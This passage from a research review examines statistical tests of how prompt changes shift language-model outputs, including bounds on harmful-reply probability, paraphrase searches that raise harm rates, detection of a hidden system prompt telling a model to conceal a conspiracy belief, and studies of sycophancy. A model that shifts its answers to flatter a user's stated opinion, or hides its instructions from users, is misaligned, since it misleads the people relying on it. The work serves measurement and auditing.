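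*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) calculates a guaranteed lower limit on the probability of a harmful reply. Its program searches the tree of possible replies, uses the model's activations to choose promising branches, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful openings it finds. This assumes that a reply with a harmful opening stays harmful however it continues. If the activations guide the search poorly, the limit is less useful but still correct. For one request to a small Llama model at temperature 1, the lower limit was about 0.0000004, while plain sampling with the same budget of 1,000 tokens gave an upper limit of 0.052. The search can prove that a harmful reply is possible, but finding none doesn't rule one out.

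### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small test set of prompts to predict how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set is to produce a given behaviour. They measure each test prompt's probability p of producing the behaviour, take the ten highest values and plot −ln(−ln p) against the logarithm of how rare such a value is. Extreme value theory suggests that the points will lie near a straight line, which Jones and colleagues extend to larger numbers of prompts.

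One method uses tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a given kind of output among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. For specific harmful outputs, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 34% were too low. The method assumes that the linear trend in the test data continues beyond it and that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

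### Rare differences between paired prompts

Of these studies, only the one by Angell and colleagues compares versions of the same prompt. They had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, and the estimated probability of a harmful reply often changed by several powers of ten. For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 was five in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in a thousand with the paraphrase most likely to get a harmful reply.

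If the answer map records only whether a reply is harmful, the TV for this pair is about 0.0015, so the pair meets a tolerance of 0.002 even though the ratio of harm probabilities is about 300 million. Plain sampling can't confirm that ratio, since ruling out a harm probability above five in a trillion would take about 600 billion runs. But a few tens of thousands of runs of each version would be enough to show that the paraphrase is at least ten times as likely to produce harm.

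Angell and colleagues report separate estimates for the two versions, but no confidence interval for their difference or ratio. Choosing the highest of 25 estimates also tends to pick one that is too high by chance, although they did confirm that plain sampling from the paraphrases with the highest estimates soon produced harmful replies.

They also used 30% of the paraphrases to forecast the worst probability among the other 70%, and the forecasts were accurate. But they split the paraphrases at random, so most requests had versions in both groups. The worst probability is presumably harder to forecast for paraphrases of a request the tester has never seen.

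## What have such tests found in real language models?

Changing a prompt's wording, the person it describes or the user's opinion often shifts a model's answer distribution by more than sampling noise can explain. Most of this evidence comes from tests of whether two distributions are equal, and these tests give little information about how far apart the distributions are. Few studies report a distance that a hospital could compare with its tolerance, and hardly any check that distance against a limit set in advance.

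### Shuffling the replies

Rauba and colleagues compare long replies using embeddings. For each pair of prompts, they measure how similar the replies to the original prompt are to each other, and how similar they are to the replies to the changed prompt. The test statistic is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between these two sets of similarity scores.

The permutation test shuffles the replies between the two prompts to estimate how large the divergence would be by chance. If both prompts have the same output distribution, the real grouping is as likely as any shuffled one, so the share of shuffles with a divergence at least as large as the observed one is a valid p-value, whatever the embedding.

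In their main experiment, Rauba and colleagues asked nine models a healthcare question with and without an instruction such as "Act as a doctor". Four medical roles should have made no difference, while four non-medical roles, such as a comedian and a child, should have changed the replies. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, none of the eight medical comparisons was significant at the 5% level, and five of the eight non-medical ones were. For seven smaller models, 7 of 28 medical comparisons and 6 of 28 non-medical ones were significant. Rauba and colleagues conclude that the smaller models are less robust. But two of those models showed no significant change for any role, and the results don't show whether they ignored the roles or their replies varied too much for the test to detect a change.

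The results also depend on how the tester measures similarity. With the original embedding model, GPT-3.5 seemed unaffected by the medical roles. With each of three other embedding models, all four medical roles had effects that were significant at the 1% level. Two distance measures gave significant results for three of the eight roles, while three versions of another measure gave significant results for all eight. The paper's summary describes the significance decisions as consistent across measures, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

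The divergence is also unreliable as a distance. In the main experiment, non-significant values ran from 0.12 to 0.28 and significant ones started at 0.24, so the ranges overlapped. The test can also miss a large change. Suppose one prompt gives "yes" half the time and "no" otherwise, the other always gives "yes", and two answers have similarity 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Half of the pairs from the first prompt match, and so do half of the pairs across prompts, so the two lists of similarities look the same although the total variation distance is 0.5. The test misses the change because it doesn't compare the replies to the second prompt with each other, and those all match.

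In another experiment, language models were asked for heart-disease advice about invented patients, and the patients' details were edited. Some edits were irrelevant, such as a new name, while others should have changed the advice, such as a different cholesterol level. With false alarms allowed on 1% of the irrelevant edits, Phi-3 had the highest detection rate for the relevant ones, but at 5%, Mistral-7B did. A "false alarm" can be a real change in the model's output after an irrelevant edit, so these rates depend on both the model and the test.

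The paper warns against reading a non-significant result as equality, and its own results show why. Of the models whose replies it compared with GPT-4's, only SmolLM and Llama 3.1 differed significantly, but the others surely don't share GPT-4's output distribution either.

### The kernel test

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, asked whether companies that sell access to an open model really serve the released version. Their test compares two sets of replies to the same prompts, but it works equally well for one model and two prompts. It uses a kernel, a similarity score for two texts, to compute the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

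MMD = average similarity within P + average similarity within Q − 2 × average similarity between P and Q

Including the similarities within both sets avoids the problem in the yes-or-no example, where the MMD is 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the kernel is 1 for matching answers and 0 otherwise, the MMD is the sum of the squared differences between the answers' probabilities. This equals twice the amount by which the disagreement between prompts exceeds the within-prompt disagreement. *AgentProv* (2026) uses this kernel to compare which tools AI agents choose, and notes that it can detect any difference in those choices given enough samples.

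Long texts rarely match exactly, so Gao and colleagues use a Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two texts have the same token. The resulting test compares token frequencies at each position, so it can miss changes in how tokens combine. If one prompt's outputs always include a warning with "today" and never with "home", and the other prompt's outputs do the reverse, the Hamming MMD can be 0 even though the TV is 1.

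The main experiments used 25 prompts that asked five Mistral and Llama models to continue passages from Wikipedia, with up to 50 tokens per reply at temperature 1. With an average of 10 replies per prompt, the kernel test had a median power of 77.4% for detecting compressed or watermarked models. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from full-precision ones. It usually detected further training after only 42 steps, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts were not. Tests that rely on exact matches, including one that used the same formula as the closeness test by Chan and colleagues, lost power quickly as the replies got longer.

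In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services, at a cost of less than a dollar each. It flagged 11 of them as different from the released model. Some differed from it more than an entirely different model would have.

This power comes from pooling about 250 replies across 25 prompts. A tester with 25 pairs of prompts could pool replies in the same way to show that some pairs differ, but not which ones. Ten replies per prompt are rarely enough to judge a single pair.

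*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a later alternative that needs only one reply per prompt from the service under test, but the tester must also have a trusted copy of the model. As Karvonen and colleagues describe it, the tester typically draws 100 replies from that copy and ranks the service's reply among them using the copy's token probabilities. If the two distributions are the same, every rank is equally likely, so an uneven spread of ranks over many prompts is evidence of a difference. Like the kernel test, this test cannot show that the distributions are the same.

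### Hidden instructions

Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, look for changes in a model's system prompt, the standing instructions that a company adds before the user's message. They use a permutation test by Levin and colleagues. The test averages the embeddings of all the replies under each system prompt, computes the cosine similarity of the two averages, and then shuffles the replies to each question between the two groups.

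Five general questions per topic were enough to detect most biased instructions. In one experiment, the system prompt told the model to believe a conspiracy theory but not to mention this belief, and the questions were about politics in general. The test was still 98% to 100% accurate for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Across all experiments, which also included Grok 4, the test detected 444 of 454 changed system prompts and raised 5 false alarms in 196 comparisons of identical ones.

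These controls rule out sampling noise as the explanation, but they don't show that the test responds to ideology specifically. Levin and colleagues designed it to detect any change of system prompt, so a neutral rewording might also trigger it. A control with neutral rewordings would have helped to check this.

### Separating wording from sampling

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, divide the variation in a model's answers into two parts. They took 1,000 questions from each of two question-answering datasets, wrote paraphrases of each question and spread 6 or 12 answers over the paraphrases. They then represented each answer as a vector and measured the spread of the vectors:

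total variance = average variance within a wording + variance between the wordings' averages

Their sensitivity score is the second part's share of the total. Averages of a few answers differ by chance, so even a model unaffected by wording scores about 1/n, where n is the number of answers per wording. With two wordings and six answers to each, that baseline is 17%. On TriviaQA, the base version of Llama 2 scored 34% and the chat version 38%. Cox and colleagues take this as evidence that training a model to chat makes it more sensitive to wording.

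That conclusion may come from a detail of the formula. To avoid dividing zero by zero, they add a small constant to the numerator and twice that constant to the denominator. A question that gets twelve identical answers therefore scores 50%. If the published scores are averages over questions, a model that ignores wording but answers 52% of the questions unanimously would score

0.52 × 50% + 0.48 × 16.7% ≈ 34%

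With 64% unanimous answers, it would score 38%. The chat model could thus have the higher score just because it repeats itself more often.

Another of their results is more convincing. They used the spread of the answers to predict which answers were wrong. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, this method ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one 79.0% of the time when it used six answers to one wording, and 84.9% of the time when it used one answer to each of six wordings. If wording had no effect on the answer distribution, using several wordings would make no difference. With 12 answers per question, using six wordings instead of one raised the figure from 79.2% to 83.6% for the Llama chat model, but only from 87.5% to 88.1% for the base model. This supports their claim about chat training, at least for models of that generation.

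The same division of variance has shown large effects of prompt wording on creative tasks. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 36% of the variance in originality to the prompt and 41% to the choice of model. Differences between repeated runs of the same model on the same prompt account for 10% to 34% of the variance in outputs.

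Some studies remove sampling noise by turning sampling off. *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts* (Alhetelah and Ahmad, 2026) tested five models under deterministic settings on 200 opinion questions with five paraphrases each, allowing only "Yes", "No" or "Neither" as answers. DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most stable, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B were more sensitive. People checked the paraphrases, whereas many studies use a model for this. But the study compared only each model's top answer, so a model would look stable if its probabilities moved a lot while its top answer stayed the same.

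*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) combines the two approaches, measuring sampling noise with 10 runs of one wording and the effect of wording with 30 versions at temperature 0. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because at temperature 0 a tiny change in a probability near one half can flip the answer. If a model refuses to answer, the paper usefully records its sampling noise as undefined instead of zero, so refusals don't count as perfect stability.

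### Swapping who the prompt is about

Yang and colleagues studied patient descriptions using both sampled answers and token probabilities. For the sampled answers, they drew 10 at temperature 0.7 for each version of 100 descriptions, using three yes-or-no triage questions and two Llama models. They then used a permutation test to compare the average Jensen–Shannon divergence with its value after shuffling each patient's answers.

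Making the patient sound unsure or more expressive changed both models' answers by more than sampling noise on all three questions. Swapping the patient's gender did so on two questions for the 70-billion-parameter model and on none for the 8-billion-parameter model. Removing gender from the description did not change either model's answers by more than sampling noise on any question.

Most of these effects were not significant against a paraphrase baseline, but that comparison used different data. The paraphrase test used token probabilities or a majority vote of three answers, while the noise test used the 10 sampled answers. Yang and colleagues therefore don't say how much of the drop is due to the paraphrases.

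Patients whose 20 answers were all the same added nothing to the permutation test, so only 7 to 80 of the 100 patients contributed, depending on the edit, question and model. Unanimous answers don't establish invariance, though, because ten "yes" answers in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a "no" probability of up to 26%.

The difference between "no worse than a paraphrase" and "within tolerance" is clearest in their reanalysis of DiscrimEval, a test of bias in decisions about people. They varied the race, gender or age of the person in 70 scenarios. On the larger Llama model, changing the person from white to Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average. None of the 14 demographic changes had a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase of the same size. Yet if "yes" starts at a probability of 0.50, an increase of 1.00 in log-odds takes it to 0.73. A pair with that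 gap fails a tolerance of 0.10, whatever a paraphrase does. (Starting from 0.99, the same increase would add less than 0.01.)

Their test on professional biographies shows the opposite pattern, with a clear effect that would mostly stay within a TV bound. They asked Qwen3-32B whether each of 4,472 people was a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which would reduce a probability of 0.50 to 0.38. But the model was nearly certain about most biographies, so the swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. Where "professor" was already very unlikely, the swap made it about 39% less likely still, which would exceed a limit of 1.5 on the ratio between the two probabilities.

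The distance can also be too small. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) asked models to predict the opinions of different demographic groups, so the predictions should have changed with the group. Replacing the entire identity in the prompt moved the predictions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model by only 3.9% of their total error. In one example, the actual opinions of people aged 18 to 29 and 50 to 64 differed by 11 percentage points, but the predictions differed by only 1.7 points. A specification therefore has to state which differences the model should ignore.

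When identity does affect a reply, the change may be mostly in the probabilities of a few tokens. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the distributions of a reply's first token after a neutral prompt and after one that reveals an identity. In the high-divergence examples the researchers inspected, 20 tokens from vocabularies of 33,000 to 152,000 accounted for over 90% of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. These were mostly the beginnings of words associated with the identity. By the data-processing inequality, the divergence between whole replies is at least as large as the divergence between their first tokens. A large first-token divergence is therefore good evidence that the reply distributions differ, but a small one doesn't show that they are close.

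### Adding the user's opinion

Sycophancy studies usually report ratios or log-odds, and some of these numbers are easy to misread. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, add a remark for or against a given answer, such as "I think maybe it's A", and calculate

S = log₁₀(share choosing the answer after a remark for it / share choosing it after a remark against it)

The tests covered six models, with 500 prompts from each of three datasets. On moral dilemmas, Mistral Large 3 had an average score of 0.52, meaning it chose the suggested verdict about 3.3 times as often after a user's remark favoring it as after one opposing it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest average, 0.13, or a factor of about 1.35. The effect generally grew as the user sounded more certain.

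These shares are proportions of prompts, each answered once at temperature 0. Changes in opposite directions on different prompts cancel out, so a score near zero doesn't show that the model ignored the remarks.

Very high scores depend on an arbitrary constant, the one millionth that Bhalla and Gligorić add to each share to avoid dividing by zero. When Mistral chose the better of two responses, its score reached 5.97. With 500 prompts, this is possible only if it chose the first response about 93% of the time after a remark for it and never after a remark against it. If it had chosen the first response just once after a remark against it, the score would have been about 2.67. The difference between the two shares, which is the natural measure for a tolerance, would have stayed at about 0.93.

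They also tried to reduce the effect on yes-or-no debate questions. Telling the models not to be sycophantic helped some and made others worse. Showing the models ten worked examples that considered the opposite opinion was more effective. At the highest level of certainty, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 1.40 to 0.02. But Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to contradict the user, did so even more.

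*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) uses token probabilities instead. Its score is the log-probability of the answer that matches the user's opinion minus that of the other answer. The test shows each of 300 philosophy questions with the options in both orders, because Gemma 2 27B is strongly biased toward option A. A model that always chose A would therefore agree with the user exactly half the time. Gemma agreed 59.7% of the time and Qwen 3 32B 84%. A model may favor the same answer without seeing the user's opinion, so this still isn't a distance between paired prompts. Measuring the opinion's effect requires the same question with no opinion or with the opposite one.

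*BASIL* makes that comparison by adding a version with no opinion to its third-party and user versions. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* separates harmful changes from helpful ones. It counts how often correct answers become wrong after a wrong opinion, and how often wrong answers become correct after a correct one. These counts are still flip rates, so for a sampled model they need a baseline from repeated runs.

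### Has any study certified a tolerance?

*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) comes closest. Dixon gave two small OpenAI models evidence about which of three states was true and read the probabilities of the three permitted answers. Before the test, he set a limit on the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the answer distributions for the original and reworded versions. He then measured each of 24 scenarios twice. The table gives the share of measurements within the limit.

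| Change to the prompt | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 93.8% | 100% |
| Evidence placed before the definitions | 70.8% | 81.3% |

Moving the evidence added no information, but it exceeded the limit far more often than paraphrasing did. Both models might pass a specification that covered only paraphrases but fail one that also covered order. Even the perfect score is limited evidence, because if none of 24 randomly chosen scenarios fails, up to about 12% of all such scenarios could still fail, at 95% confidence.

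Dixon also reports TV, so his results are easy to compare with a tolerance. In 12 scenarios per model, adding an irrelevant administrative sentence shifted the answer distribution by an average of 0.047 for the first model and 0.072 for the second. With a tolerance of 0.05, the first average would be just inside and the second outside, but both estimates are uncertain and an average can hide larger shifts in single scenarios. Contradictory evidence caused larger shifts, of 0.174 and 0.258, and nearly always moved the estimates in the right direction. Testing with contradictory evidence catches a model that passes the irrelevant-sentence test only because it always gives the same answer.

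The main studies differ in what their results can support:

| Study | What changed | Data | Type of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rauba and colleagues | Assigned role, patient details | Sampled replies | Test of equality |
| Gao and colleagues | Model being served | About 10 replies to each of 25 prompts | Test of equality, estimated MMD |
| Kröger and Barkett | System prompt | Sampled replies to five questions | Test of equality |
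| Cox and colleagues | Wording | 6 or 12 answers per question | Share of variance |
| Yang and colleagues | Patient's gender, style | 10 answers per prompt, or token probabilities | Test of equality, comparison with paraphrases |
| Bhalla and Gligorić | User's opinion | One answer to each of 500 prompts | Ratio of shares |
| Dixon | Wording, order, evidence | Token probabilities in 12 or 24 scenarios | Distance, share within a fixed limit |

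None of them gives a confidence limit on the TV for each pair of prompts, which a certificate would need. Equivalence tests are more common for average accuracy. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) uses one with a margin of two percentage points to check whether compression makes a model less accurate. It also checks whether the evaluations behind published claims that compression is harmless had enough questions to support those claims. If compression changed whether the answer was correct on 5% of questions, with gains and losses balanced, the test would need about 1,100 questions to give the model an 80% chance of passing.

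For short answers, cost doesn't explain the lack of certificates for pairs of prompts. Yang and colleagues' sampled experiment used five versions of each of 100 descriptions, with three questions per version, or 1,500 prompts per model. Collecting 190 answers per prompt instead of 10 would be enough to certify a typical matching pair at a tolerance of 0.10. That would take 285,000 answers per model, which would cost about three dollars at the price Acharyya and colleagues paid for one-word answers from a small model.
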